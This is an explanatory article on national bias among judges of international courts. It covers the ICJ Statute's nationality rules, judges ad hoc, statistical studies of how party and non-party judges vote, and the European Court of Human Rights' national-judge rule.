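# National bias on international courts and how nationality balancing tries to offset it

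## How international judges are chosen and what counts as national bias

National bias on an international court is a judge's tendency to favour the state whose nationality the judge holds, the state that made the appointment, or states much like it, for reasons that are not legal ones. The worry is about as old as the world courts themselves. Kirchmair (2022), in *Moving the International Court of Justice from Bilateralism*, traces it back to 1920, when the drafters of a statute for the first such court, the Permanent Court of International Justice, argued over what to do about a judge whose own country was in the dispute. They let the judge stay and gave the other side a judge as well. Their choice, to balance nationalities on the bench instead of removing them, still holds at that court's successor. (The bench, here and throughout, means all the judges who sit in a given case.)

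### What an international court does

An international court is a standing body of judges that states set up by treaty to decide cases under international law. Larsson, Squatrito and colleagues (2019), in *Selection and Appointment in International Adjudication*, compared 24 of them, nearly all of those that opened between 1945 and 2010 with judges on fixed terms. In eight, all regional, the number of judges is equal or proportional to the number of member states. The rest, including every global court, have a fixed number of seats, so most member states have no judge of their own at any given time. The courts also hear different kinds of cases. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, while the European Court of Human Rights hears individuals' complaints against governments.

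The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. Its rules are in its Statute, a treaty annexed to the UN Charter, which the court publishes in full. Only states can be parties to its cases, and its judgments bind them and cannot be appealed. The court also gives advisory opinions on legal questions from UN bodies. The Center on International Cooperation's *Electing ICJ Judges* (2026) mentions recent opinions on climate change, the territories that Israel occupies and the right to strike. An advisory opinion has no formal winner or loser, and the body that asked for it usually decides what to do with it.

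No state has to appear before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) unless it has agreed to. The ICJ's *The Court at a glance* describes three ways of agreeing. Two states can jointly submit a dispute. A state can sign a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court, and more than 300 treaties have one. Or a state can declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has made the same declaration, often with reservations about the kinds of case it will accept. A government sued against its wishes therefore tends to begin by denying that it ever consented. Germany did this in September 2026, arguing that the judges had no jurisdiction over Nicaragua's claim that German support for Israel was "facilitating genocide" in Gaza, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026). The judges themselves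 settle such objections under Article 36 of the Statute.

Consent matters to the question of bias because a state that can refuse a court's jurisdiction will want to know who would judge it. Kirchmair argues that submitting a dispute to a third person makes sense only if that person stands at some distance from both sides, because a party that knew the judge was closer to its opponent would have no reason to do so. The stakes can be very high. In November 2026 the ICJ ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, its first such finding against any state (Justice in Conflict, *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide*, 2026).

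### Fifteen judges and a majority vote

The ICJ has fifteen elected judges, and under Article 3 no two may be nationals of the same state. A person with two nationalities counts as a national of the state where he or she ordinarily exercises civil and political rights. This rule is relevant to people like Dapo Akande, who won a seat in November 2026 as the United Kingdom's candidate. *The 2026 ICJ Election* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, describes him as a "Nigerian-British professor".

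The UN General Assembly and the Security Council elect ICJ judges in separate secret ballots, and a candidate needs an absolute majority in both. Judges serve nine-year terms and may stand for re-election, with five seats filled every three years. Xinhua's *5 jurists elected judges of Int'l Court of Justice* (2026) lists two of the five winners in November 2026, Mahmoud Hmoud of Jordan and Phoebe Okowa of Kenya, as incumbents. Larsson and colleagues point out that a judge who wants another term has a reason to please whoever controls it, although re-election also gives states some hold over judges who stray far from what the treaties were meant to do. They see this trade-off between independence and accountability as unavoidable under any appointment rule. The Statute otherwise gives governments little to threaten an ICJ judge with. Only a unanimous vote of the other judges can remove a judge,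 and the General Assembly may not cut a judge's salary during the term. Judges may not hold political office or practise another profession.

After the hearings, the judges deliberate in secret and decide by a majority of those present. If the votes are equal, the president, whom the judges elect from among themselves for three years, has a casting vote. A full bench of fifteen cannot tie, but a tie is possible when one judge stands aside or when a party without a judge of its nationality adds one for the case. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *First Among Equals* (2026), the president also organises the deliberations, guides the discussion and, unless in the minority, sits on the committee that drafts the judgment.

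ICJ judges deliberate in secret, but their votes are public. A judgment gives the judges' reasons and the names of those who took part, and any judge who disagrees with all or part of it may publish a separate opinion. Modern judgments also list which judges voted for and against each point decided. Researchers can therefore compare judges' votes with their nationalities across cases, and the statistical literature on national bias at the ICJ depends on these records.

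### Nationality inside the Statute

Taken alone, Articles 2 and 20 would make a judge's nationality irrelevant. Article 2 provides for a body of independent judges, "elected regardless of their nationality" from people of high moral character who are qualified for the highest judicial office in their own countries or are recognised experts in international law. Article 20 requires each judge to declare in open court, before starting work, that he or she will act "impartially and conscientiously".

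Several articles of the Statute of the International Court of Justice take judges' nationality into account. Article 3 allows only one judge per state, presumably because the drafters thought that two compatriots on one bench might be a problem. Article 9 requires the electors to bear in mind that the bench as a whole should represent the world's "main forms of civilization" and "principal legal systems". Under Article 31, a judge may still sit in a case to which his or her own state is a party, and a party with no judge of its nationality on the bench may choose one, known as a judge ad hoc.

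The last paragraph of Article 31 requires a judge ad hoc to satisfy Article 2 and make the declaration in Article 20, as other judges must. There is a tension here, since a state picks this judge because the opposing state already has a judge of its nationality on the court, and the judge must then promise to be impartial. Article 17 bars a judge who has previously acted in the same case as counsel for one of the parties, or as a member of another court, but a judge who is a citizen of one of the parties may stay.

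*Impartiality and Bias at the International Court of Justice* (Hernández, 2012) explains the pressure on judges to represent somebody as partly a legacy of arbitration, from which international adjudication grew and which rests on the consent of the two sides. Governments talk as if judges do represent their countries. On the day of Akande's election, the British government announced it in *UK judge takes on key role in upholding international law* (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, 2026), although the Statute contains no such position as a "UK judge".

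### Independence and impartiality

Lawyers usually distinguish between a judge's independence and impartiality. Kirchmair takes this distinction from the legal scholar Anja Seibert-Fohr. Independence is freedom from outside influence, such as threats, inducements or direct interference with a decision. Impartiality concerns the judge's own predispositions about the dispute, the parties or their arguments.

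Judges can lose their independence without losing their impartiality, and vice versa. The independence of the International Criminal Court is currently under attack. Its president, Tomoko Akane, told the UN General Assembly on 2 November 2026 that nine of the court's eighteen judges were under United States sanctions and that a Moscow court had sentenced six serving judges in their absence to terms of between three and a half and fifteen years (Akane, 2026, *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*). None of this is evidence that the judges favour any side. Conversely, a judge whom no government has pressured may still find it hard to believe that her own country broke the law. National bias is mainly a failure of impartiality, though it can have an outside cause, for instance when a judge hopes that the home government will back another term.

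A judge can be accused of partiality without being accused of national bias. After the November 2026 election, Danny Danon, an Israeli diplomat, called the result evidence of the UN's bias. ‘Troubling résumés’ (Eichner, 2026) reported as grounds for concern that Hmoud, from Jordan, had accused Israel of war crimes and that Okowa, from Kenya, had advised Namibia in proceedings that involved Israel. Such objections can arise even when the judge's home state is not a party to the case. A judge's view of a state counts as national bias if it comes from the position of the judge's home state or its allies, but it is a legal opinion, perhaps a mistaken one, if it comes from the judge's own reading of the law. It can be very hard for outsiders to tell which it is.

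Hernández doubts that impartiality has a fixed meaning. He asks what a judge is supposed to be impartial in relation to, and notes that closeness to a question can distort judgment or inform it. He argues that at the ICJ the word has mostly meant independence and equal treatment of the parties, so that the outcome depends only on the dispute. A judge could meet this procedural standard and still start by assuming that their home state is probably right.

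### Why a vote for the home state is not proof

A judge who votes for her own state may do so because it has the better case. That is the obvious explanation if fourteen colleagues vote with her, but it may also be true when she is alone, since she may be the only one who understood the point. Larsson and colleagues observe that at the European Court of Human Rights, the judge from the accused state often makes sure that the others read its domestic law correctly. Someone who knows a legal system from the inside will sometimes see merit in an argument that outsiders find strange, so a judge can have legal reasons for a vote that matches her nationality.

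Hernández, a former law clerk to two ICJ judges, regards theories based only on national bias as incomplete, because a judge's vote also reflects training in a legal tradition, an earlier career in diplomacy or legal practice, loyalty to the institution and a view of the judge's role. Outsiders also cannot check what influenced a vote, because the deliberations are secret. He quotes Rosalyn Higgins, a British judge who became the ICJ's president: "Only those present in the Deliberation Chamber can know what views were held". He concludes that there is no evidence of the judges systematically voting according to their preferences.

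The argument works well against anyone who infers bias from a single vote, but it is much weaker against a pattern of votes. Secrecy covers the judges' reasons, but their votes are public and can be compared. A party judge is a national of a party or was chosen by that party for the case, and all the others are non-party judges. Both groups read the same pleadings and hear the same lawyers, so the strength of a state's case cannot by itself explain why its party judge would support it more often than the rest of the bench does over many cases. The evidence is stronger when both sides have a party judge and each regularly backs the state he or she is tied to on the same question, because the law cannot have been with both of them. Legal tradition might still account for part of the gap, and a fair test has to allow for it. Hernández does not run such a test, and he says that his article leaves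 national bias and the nationality of judges to other authors. Some of those authors, whose work Larsson and colleagues review, find that ICJ judges tend to favour their home states and states that resemble them politically and economically.

Kirchmair argues that because judges' mental states are hard to examine, the test should be whether known facts about a judge's interests and allegiances give others a reasonable concern about bias. He cites Thomas Buergenthal, an American judge who dissented in 2004 when the ICJ allowed an Egyptian colleague, Nabil Elaraby, to sit in the advisory proceedings on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory. Buergenthal described judicial ethics as "matters of perception and of sensibility". On this view, a court may have good reason to act on nationality even if the judge would have been fair, because the losing state has to live with the judgment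 and will look at who voted for it.

Courts have four main remedies for national bias. They can let a party without a judge of its own nationality choose one for the case, so that any bias toward one side is offset by bias toward the other. They can spread seats across regions and legal systems, which makes it harder for one group of like-minded states to hold a majority. They can keep judges out of cases that involve their home state, as Larsson and colleagues find the African Court of Human and Peoples' Rights does. Or they can hide how each judge voted, as the Court of Justice of the European Union does, so that a government cannot reward or punish its own judge for how they voted.

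## How ICJ judges have voted

### Early counts

In 1933 Hersch Lauterpacht, an international lawyer who later became an ICJ judge, observed that judges of the Permanent Court of International Justice tended to support their own countries. Other scholars later counted the votes, and *Birds of a Feather* (Chang 2017), a doctoral dissertation on ICJ voting, reviews their work. William Samore examined 42 contentious cases (disputes between states) and 13 advisory opinions from the two world courts between 1922 and 1955. Party judges voted for their own state (for judges ad hoc, the state that appointed them) about 80% of the time. The rate was 69% for elected judges and 90% for judges ad hoc.

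Suh (1969), in *Voting Behavior of National Judges in International Courts*, extended the count to August 1967 and collected 203 votes by party judges. Ma and Guo (2017), in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, break down these votes by type of judge. Judges ad hoc backed their governments in 108 of 119 votes (91%), and elected judges did so in about 70% of the other 84. Together, that is about 167 of 203 votes, which matches the overall figure of 82% that later writers quote from Suh's study.

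Individual records help explain the difference between elected and ad hoc judges. Arnold McNair, an elected British judge, voted 15 times in cases to which Britain was a party and dissented in its favour four times. J. J. Caicedo Castilla, Colombia's judge ad hoc in its asylum dispute with Peru, cast eight votes, five of them dissents for Colombia. He gave no written reasons for two of those dissents.

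Kuijer (1997) reports a higher figure in *Voting Behaviour and National Bias in the European Court of Human Rights*, which compares that court with the ICJ. Ma and Guo quote its finding that the national judge sided with the home government in almost 94% of disputes, with four exceptions. Kuijer counted disputes, while Suh counted each question on which the judges voted, so a judge who supported the government on the main point and opposed it on a minor one could look more loyal in Kuijer's count. The unit of counting cannot fully explain the difference, though, because Adam Smith also counted by case and arrived at about 80% in 2005, according to Chang.

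### Testing for bias without a right answer

These percentages mean little without some idea of how often the home state should have won. The ideal test would compare each judge's votes with the correct legal answer in every dispute. Posner and de Figueiredo (2004), in *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?*, looked for patterns in the votes instead, because the correct answer is rarely obvious and an unbiased judge can still make a mistake. The final article, *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo 2005), ranks some effects differently from this August 2004 draft.

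Their null hypothesis, the claim that a statistical test tries to reject, was that ICJ judges are unbiased, meaning that only relevant legal considerations, such as the proper reading of a treaty, influence their votes. If so, a judge from state X should be no more likely than a judge from state Y to vote for X or for an ally of X. Unbiased judges may still disagree, as lawyers do, but their disagreements should be random or follow legal differences, and should not line up with politics.

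The draft covers 56 contentious cases between 1946 and 2004 in which the judges voted on substantive questions. Posner and de Figueiredo gave each judge's vote in a case the value 1 if it favoured the applicant, the state that brought the case, and 0 if it favoured the respondent. (Where two states submitted a dispute jointly, the labels are arbitrary.) Their regression has this form:

vote for the applicant = β1 + β2 × nationality matches + β3 × other matches + β4 × controls

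The nationality matches are two variables that equal 1 or 0. In a case brought by the United States against Iran, the American judge has a 1 for matching the applicant, the Iranian judge has a 1 for matching the respondent, and all other judges have 0 for both. The other matches record whether the judge's home state resembles or is allied with one of the parties. The controls include the type of dispute and the basis of the Court's jurisdiction. Because the outcome has only two possible values, the analysis uses a probit model, which estimates how each variable changes the probability of a vote for the applicant.

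Differences in the strength of cases and in judges' personal habits could distort the result, so Posner and de Figueiredo added fixed effects to some versions of the regression. A judge fixed effect is a separate term for each judge, which absorbs habits such as a general sympathy for applicants. A case fixed effect is a separate term for each case, which absorbs whatever made the applicant's arguments seem strong or weak to the whole bench. With both in the model, the estimate depends on differences between judges who heard the same case, after adjusting for each judge's habits. Judges with a single vote, mostly judges ad hoc, drop out, and unanimous cases have no differences to explain, so the sample in the draft falls from 1,437 votes to 1,157.

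Judges still tended to favour their home states. In the simplest model, the coefficients were 0.40 for a match with the applicant and −0.42 for a match with the respondent. Posner and de Figueiredo take this to mean that a judge is about 90% likely to vote for the home state, whether it is the applicant or the respondent. With both kinds of fixed effect, the coefficients were 0.52 and −0.55. The published article also gives a figure of about 90%.

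In the draft's raw counts, party judges voted for their own state in 72 of 81 votes when it was the applicant and in 71 of 79 when it was the respondent. The draft gives rates for "nonparty" judges of 48.4% for applicants and 47.0% for respondents. These should add up to 100%, since every vote goes to one side or the other, but they add up to 95%, apparently because each rate includes the opposing side's party judges. The 1,356 "nonparty" votes and the 81 votes of the applicants' judges together make up the whole dataset of 1,437. Without the opposing judges, non-party judges voted for the applicant in 648 of 1,277 votes, or 51%, and the gap between party and non-party judges shrinks slightly, to between 38 and 41 percentage points.

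Almost the same gap appears in a later period. Of the 32 cases that the ICJ decided between 2005 and 2016, Ma and Guo analyzed the 18 in which the judges voted on substantive issues, a total of 270 votes. Of the 35 party judges, 31 voted for their own state, while non-party judges split 51% to 49% between applicants and respondents. A party judge was 37 percentage points more likely than a non-party judge to support the applicant and 40 percentage points more likely to support the respondent. Only two of the 35 were elected judges, Bruno Simma of Germany and Hisashi Owada of Japan, and both voted for their home states. The other 33 were judges ad hoc, so the result mostly reflects their votes.

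In all four exceptions, the court ruled unanimously on the main claims. France's judge ad hoc voted against France in 2008, when Djibouti complained that France had broken a treaty on legal assistance. The judges chosen by Ukraine, Nicaragua and Burkina Faso voted against those states in boundary cases in 2009, 2012 and 2013. So in these 18 cases, no party judge voted against their own state on the main question unless every other judge did too.

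In Suh's figures, elected judges supported their own side about 20 percentage points less often than judges ad hoc did. Posner and de Figueiredo found the two groups nearly level, with elected judges backing their home state in 49 of 56 votes (88%) and judges ad hoc backing the state that appointed them in 94 of 104 (90%). Suh's data include the ICJ's predecessor, and the two studies count votes differently, so it is hard to tell whether elected judges' voting changed or the difference comes from the method.

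### Why the non-party judges matter more

A lean of 40 points may have little effect on who wins. There are usually two party judges, one on each side, and if both vote for their own state, their votes cancel out. Suh lists nine close decisions of the two courts, two of them ties that the president broke. Party judges voted on opposite sides in all nine. In eight, they split one to one, so the result would have been the same without them.

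The ninth was the 1931 advisory opinion on a proposed customs union between Germany and Austria, which the Permanent Court of International Justice adopted by 8 votes to 7. The votes of judges from interested states cancel out only when there are equal numbers on each side. Here the French and Italian judges were in the majority and the German judge was in the minority, and without those three the vote would have been 6 to 6.

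The remaining judges, usually thirteen to fifteen, decide the case, and nothing in the procedure makes their leanings cancel out. If eight of thirteen non-party judges come from one bloc, and each is somewhat more likely to favour a state from that bloc, a party from outside it starts at a disadvantage. Having its own judge would offset only one vote. Posner and de Figueiredo therefore consider the 90% figure of limited importance and the behaviour of non-party judges the main question.

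In the 1966 *South West Africa* case, Ethiopia and Liberia challenged South Africa's rule over what is now Namibia. The judges split 7 to 7, and the president's casting vote decided the case for South Africa. The two judges chosen by the parties voted on opposite sides, so the other twelve were also evenly split. The ruling persuaded many newly independent states that the ICJ favoured the old colonial powers.

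ICJ judges do not often divide so evenly. Chang counted 346 claims in contentious cases between 1946 and 2015, leaving out the votes of party judges, and found that at most one judge dissented in 62% of them. The winning side received less than 70% of the votes in only 37 claims (11%). Bloc voting could change the result only when the bench is close to evenly split, but those may well be the cases that governments care about most.

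### Wealth, democracy, language, region and NATO

To find out whether non-party judges favour states like their own, Posner and de Figueiredo measured how similar each judge's home state was to the two parties. For wealth, they took the difference in income per head between the home state and the respondent, and subtracted the difference between the home state and the applicant. The result is positive when the judge's state, rich or poor, is closer in wealth to the applicant and negative when it is closer to the respondent. They built a democracy measure in the same way from the scores in Polity IV, a dataset that rates how democratic each country is. For region and military alliance, they used yes-or-no matches.

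In the published article, they report strong evidence that judges favour states about as wealthy as their own, weaker evidence that they favour states with similar political systems, and still weaker evidence that they favour states with a similar language and religion. They found weak or no evidence that regional or military alignment matters. In the draft, they had called the evidence on political systems strong. They may have changed their minds because, in the draft's regressions, the democracy effect was highly significant but fell to zero when the wealth measure was added to the same equation. Rich countries tend to be democracies, so the two measures partly capture the same thing.

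The wealth result is steadier, and was significant at the 1% level in every version of the model in the draft. But income figures were missing for about half of the votes. The fullest version, with every variable and both kinds of fixed effect, used only 385 votes, and Posner and de Figueiredo warned readers to take it "with a grain of salt".

The effects of region and alliance are harder to interpret. The draft gives raw figures for five kinds of bloc, including the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states. Each cell below shows the share of votes for the applicant and the number of votes.

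| Bloc the judge's state belongs to | Only applicant in bloc | Only respondent in bloc | Both in bloc | Neither in bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 51% of 123 | 36% of 157 | 50% of 331 | 54% of 830 |
| NATO | 57% of 54 | 31% of 171 | 48% of 105 | 54% of 1,102 |
| European Union | 59% of 44 | 17% of 65 | 33% of 3 | 52% of 1,325 |
| OECD | 67% of 12 | 25% of 171 | 57% of 153 | 54% of 1,101 |
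| Permanent members of the Security Council | 63% of 41 | 45% of 107 | 38% of 8 | 50% of 1,216 |

Judges from NATO states voted for the applicant 31% of the time when only the respondent was in NATO, against 54% when neither party was. This suggests bloc voting, at least against applicants from outside the bloc, but the raw figures exaggerate any such loyalty. The figures for the European Union and the OECD each add up to 1,437, so they must include the party judges, who side with their own state about nine times in ten. A French judge voting for France would count as a European judge voting for a European state.

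When the regressions control for nationality, the pattern mostly disappears or reverses. Judges were less likely to vote for an applicant from their own region, the opposite of what Posner and de Figueiredo had predicted. NATO judges seemed to favour NATO respondents when nationality was the only other variable, but the sign reversed in the full model. Posner and de Figueiredo called the reversal probably spurious, because NATO judges voted very differently in the cases where income data were missing. Many NATO members are also rich European democracies, and when traits nearly always occur together, a regression cannot separate their effects, a problem called multicollinearity. The weak or absent evidence of alliance bias therefore does not rule out an effect.

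Ma and Guo used the same measures for 2005 to 2016 and found no effect of wealth or democracy. They suggest that the end of the Cold War may have made such divisions less important, though they also mention that the mix of cases was different. Their dataset is about a fifth to a quarter the size of Posner and de Figueiredo's, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

Ma and Guo did find some evidence that a shared language is linked to how judges vote. Non-party judges whose home state had the same majority language as the respondent voted for it in 11 of 14 votes (79%), compared with 47% for other judges. But judges who shared the applicant's language voted for it in only 7 of 16, slightly less often than the rest. Ma and Guo point out that in six of the nine votes against such an applicant, the respondent had the same language too. In their full regression, the effect for respondents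 is significant only at the 10% level. They call this strong evidence, which seems overstated for a result based on 14 votes.

### Judges and the General Assembly

Other researchers have looked at which judges vote together, without deciding in advance which traits of their home states matter. Their early results conflict, according to Chang's account. In 1975, G. Terry found that judges from Communist states agreed with one another about as often as with other judges. In 1978, Thomas Hensley calculated how often each pair of judges voted the same way on 81 claims on which the judges had disagreed. He found a group of West European judges and a separate Communist pair, and the gap between West European and Communist judges was widest in Cold War disputes. In 1987, Edith Brown Weiss reported no lasting regional or political alignments.

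Part of the trouble is that judges who never sat together have no rate of agreement. Hensley dealt with this by reducing the number of judges he compared from 48 to 14. Chang used the judges from the five permanent members of the Security Council, who are nearly always on the bench, as a common reference point. The agreement rates of two judges with each of the five give two sets of coordinates, and the distance between them measures how differently the two judges vote. Judges from India and Pakistan never heard a case together between 1946 and 1966, but their rates can still be compared:

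| | Judge from India | Judge from Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with China | 66.67% | 90.91% |
| Agreement with France | 33.33% | 77.78% |
| Agreement with the Soviet Union | 66.67% | 63.63% |
| Agreement with the United Kingdom | 66.67% | 66.67% |
| Agreement with the United States | 100% | 100% |

Chang squares the five differences, adds them and takes the square root, which gives a distance of 50.72. This distance may rest on very few votes. All the Indian percentages are multiples of one third, as they would be if the judge had shared only three votes with each colleague, and one different vote would then move a percentage by 33 points. Chang grouped judges by these distances in three periods, 1946 to 1966, 1967 to 1984 and 1985 to 2015. Contrary to Posner and de Figueiredo's finding, Chang concludes that judges vote closely with those from their home states' regional and military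 partners. Chang thinks that pooling the Court's whole history may have hidden temporary divisions, such as the one between colonial powers and former colonies in the 1960s.

More recently, Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, estimated an ideal point, or position on a scale, for each judge. The estimates use all non-unanimous votes up to January 2023, since unanimous votes cannot separate one judge from another. The method, item response modelling, is best known from educational testing, where it estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. For a court, judges replace pupils and votes replace questions. Each vote has a dividing point on the scale, and a judge far to one side of it will very probably vote one way.

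The researcher has to work out afterwards what the scale represents. Dyevre found that ICJ judges divide mainly between pro-Western and anti-Western positions, as states do in the UN General Assembly. He then compared the judges with earlier estimates of countries' ideal points, based on General Assembly votes. Judges were more likely to disagree with each other when their home states' ideal points were further apart. Judges from more pro-Western states were also less likely to favour an anti-Western state appearing before the Court.

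This is probably the best evidence that the leanings of non-party judges follow international politics. It may also explain why Posner and de Figueiredo found so little on alliances. NATO membership only separates members from non-members, while a General Assembly score also places the many states that belong to no alliance. Dyevre had to leave out unanimous decisions, so his results describe only how judges vote when they disagree. A match between a judge's votes and the home government's also does not establish that the government influenced the judge, because the two may simply share the same outlook.

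A standard illustration is the ICJ's ruling in the case Ukraine brought against Russia soon after the full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukraine argued that Russia had abused the Genocide Convention by using false claims of genocide in eastern Ukraine as a pretext. On 16 March 2022 the Court issued an interim order requiring Russia to suspend its military operations. The vote was 13 to 2, with Kirill Gevorgian of Russia and Xue Hanqin of China dissenting. Yves Daudet, a French lawyer whom Ukraine had chosen as judge ad hoc, voted with the majority.

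Gevorgian voted as the figures for party judges would suggest, and Xue's vote fits the division that Dyevre describes. Other votes fit these patterns less well. The Indian judge, Dalveer Bhandari, voted for the order, although India, like China, had abstained two weeks earlier when the General Assembly deplored the invasion. Gevorgian and Xue also voted with the other judges to tell both states not to make the dispute worse.

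### Objections to the inference

The same order shows that a lone or unpopular vote is not necessarily a mistake. The two dissenters doubted that the Genocide Convention, the only basis for the Court's jurisdiction, covered what was essentially a dispute over the use of force. In February 2024 the Court itself held that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claim that Russia's use of force had violated the convention. A researcher who had treated the majority's view in 2022 as the right answer would have had to reconsider. That is a good argument for Posner and de Figueiredo's decision to compare judges with one another instead of with a correct outcome. As a result, their method can detect a lean in a group of votes but cannot identify which votes were wrong.

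Another objection is that the cases that reach a judgment will often be ones on which reasonable lawyers differ, because states can settle at any stage and have most reason to do so when the law is clear. Posner and de Figueiredo accept that judges might follow the law where it is clear and favour their own side only where it is not. They think this unlikely, but Ma and Guo's four exceptions fit it rather well, since party judges voted against their own states in precisely the cases where no judge saw room for doubt. This selection would not explain the gap between party and non-party judges, who heard the same hard cases, but it would make the 90% figure a poor guide to how a judge would vote in an easy one.

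The results also depend on what counts as a vote for a state. Researchers who code by case have to reduce several votes to one. Ma and Guo count a judge as favouring the applicant if the judge supported all or a significant part of what it asked for. In the 2015 judgment on Croatia's genocide claim against Serbia, they record fifteen votes for Serbia and two for Croatia, including that of the judge Croatia had appointed. The Court also unanimously rejected Serbia's counter-claim, so the judge Serbia had appointed voted against Serbia on that point, but coding by case leaves this vote out. Coding by issue would include it, but would give a minor procedural question the same weight as the main claim, and a case with ten issues would count ten times.

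Posner and de Figueiredo looked for evidence of bias in this difference. An applicant usually has to win every issue, while a respondent needs to win only one, for example on jurisdiction. A biased judge who wanted to hide the bias could support the home state on only as many issues as it needed to win. In the draft, judges from applicant states favoured their own side in 77% of cases and on 85% of issues. Judges from respondent states favoured theirs in 85% of cases and on 80% of issues. Posner and de Figueiredo call this a small clue, consistent with judges masking their bias. It is very weak evidence, because an honest judge would produce the same pattern. A judge who accepts most of an applicant's arguments but rejects an essential one will favour the applicant on most issues and still vote against it overall.

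Smith took a more favourable view of the judges in 2005. He calculated that the share of party judges' votes against their own state had risen from 18% to 24% since Suh's study, and he interpreted this as a sign that governments were losing influence. He attributed the change to a growing community of international lawyers with its own professional ethics. But Chang notes that Suh coded by claim and Smith by case, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Case-level figures from two other studies do not suggest a rise. In Posner and de Figueiredo's draft, 17 of 160 party votes up to 2004 went against the judge's own state, and in Ma and Guo's data 4 of 35 did from 2005 to 2016. Both shares are about 11%, though nearly all the later votes came from judges ad hoc.

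Smith also argued that ideology could not be the main influence on ICJ judges, because agreement between West European and Russian judges fell after the Cold War when it should have risen. He was assuming that the disagreement between Russia and the West ended with the Soviet Union, but Dyevre's results, which cover three more decades, suggest that it continued. Chang also points out that Smith counted China as part of the Communist bloc throughout, although the Nationalist government nominated the first two Chinese judges.

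Hernández doubts the proof of national bias, partly because deliberations are secret, and cites Smith as having refuted any idea of it. That claim goes further than the findings of a study in which judges supported their own governments about 80% of the time. Hernández also argues that similar legal training gives the judges a shared view of their role, and that it is impossible to tell Western and non-Western judges apart by their legal reasoning. Of the fifteen judges in 2012, six had done postgraduate work in the United Kingdom, five in the United States and three in France. Rosalyn Higgins, the former ICJ president, made a related point in reply to Posner, writing that exchanges between the judges "in no way reflect tired stereotypes".

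Shared training may well help explain why the ICJ is so often nearly unanimous. It cannot explain why party judges depart from the rest of the bench, since their colleagues have much the same training. Edvard Hambro, a former registrar of the Court whom Hernández also cites, thought that votes sometimes appear to follow nationality because countries teach international law differently, and that governments do not instruct the judges. Differences in teaching could account for some of the language effect and for some agreement between judges from similar states. They are less convincing as an explanation when a judge ad hoc comes from a third country. In 1948 Albania's judge ad hoc, the Czechoslovak Igor Daxner, was the only member of the bench to deny that the ICJ had jurisdiction over Britain's claim against Albania. His legal education was not Albanian, but Albania had chosen him, and states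 may pick people who already agree with them.

Yugoslavia sued ten NATO states for taking part in the 1999 bombing of its territory. The ICJ removed the cases against Spain and the United States from its list in June 1999 because it plainly had no jurisdiction over them, but the other eight were still pending when Posner and de Figueiredo wrote their draft. They used their model to forecast each judge's vote in the case against France. By their estimates, the Yugoslav judge ad hoc had a 94% chance of voting for Yugoslavia and the French judge a 27% chance. For half of the sixteen judges on their list, the probability was between 47% and 55%. They rounded each probability to a vote for or against Yugoslavia and predicted an 8 to 8 tie, which the Court's Chinese president would break in favour of France. They described the forecast as tentative. Oddly, it put the Dutch judge on Yugoslavia's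 side even though the Netherlands was a defendant in one of the parallel cases.

The ICJ gave its judgment on 15 December 2004. France won, as forecast, but the vote was unanimous. The judges held that the Court had no jurisdiction because Serbia and Montenegro, as Yugoslavia had by then become, was not a member of the United Nations when it brought the case in 1999, and so the Court had not been open to it. Serbia and Montenegro's own judge ad hoc voted with the others. Seven judges objected to the majority's reasoning in a joint declaration, but they did not divide as the model would have suggested. The forecast had placed three of them, including the French judge, on France's side and four on Yugoslavia's. A model of this kind can suggest who will dissent if the bench divides, but this one did not predict a unanimous vote.

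## Why judges lean towards their own state: evidence from the European Court of Human Rights

The voting record of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) is good evidence that party judges lean towards their own side, but it is hard to tell from it why they do. Most of them are judges ad hoc, and many sit in only one case, so researchers cannot compare their votes in cases involving their own state with their votes in other cases. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints that a government has broken the European Convention on Human Rights, allows that comparison. Every member state has one judge there, who sits in cases against the home state and in many more against other states.

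### Four explanations for the same vote

Governments may select loyal people. A government usually knows a candidate's career and opinions, so it can put forward someone it expects to be sympathetic without instructions or threats.

Judges may also fear for their careers. A judge who hopes for a second term, an ambassadorship or a seat on a national supreme court has a reason not to annoy the people who fill these posts, even if the judge was independent when appointed.

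Judges may also identify with their country or its legal culture, even if nobody chose them for it or pressured them. A lawyer who has spent thirty years in one legal system may find its practices normal and see no violation in one that shocks a foreign colleague. This sympathy could easily extend to countries with similar laws or a shared history.

The last possibility is that judges follow their own policy views. A human rights court often has to decide how much freedom to leave to governments. A judge who believes in leaving them a lot will often vote for the home government, but just as often for other governments. Someone who looks only at the judge's votes in home cases could mistake this for national bias.

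| Explanation | When the home state is accused | When another state is accused | If judges can no longer seek a second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments select loyal people | The judge leans towards it from the start | No particular lean | Judges already on the court vote as before |
| Judges fear for their careers | The judge leans towards it, more so with a post at stake | No lean, unless that state can help or harm the judge | The lean shrinks |
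| Judges identify with their country or culture | The judge leans towards it | The judge leans towards similar or friendly states | No change |
| Judges have policy views | The judge treats it like any other state | The judge is equally strict or lenient with all | No change |

The explanations overlap, since a government can choose a judge for their policy views. A judge may also lean towards the home state for the innocent reason that they know its law better than the other judges do. This effect should not depend on whether the judge can serve a second term.

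### The judge who always sits

Under Article 26 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the judge elected for the accused state, known as the national judge, automatically sits on the case. This applies both in the ordinary chambers of seven judges and in the Grand Chamber of seventeen, which takes the most important cases. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judicial formations & Administrative entities*, the Court's president, vice-presidents and section presidents also sit in the Grand Chamber, and the Court draws lots for the remaining places.

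The Convention requires judges to sit in cases against their home state when the panel has seven or seventeen members, where the others can outvote them. This rule does not cover smaller panels. A single judge, who can reject a clearly inadmissible complaint alone, may not examine complaints against his or her home state. A committee of three may invite the national judge to replace one of its members but does not have to.

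Unlike most ICJ cases, a typical Strasbourg case has only one party judge. The applicant is an individual and cannot choose a judge, so no opposing party judge offsets a national judge's lean towards the government. If seating a national judge produced strong bias, it would always work against the applicant.

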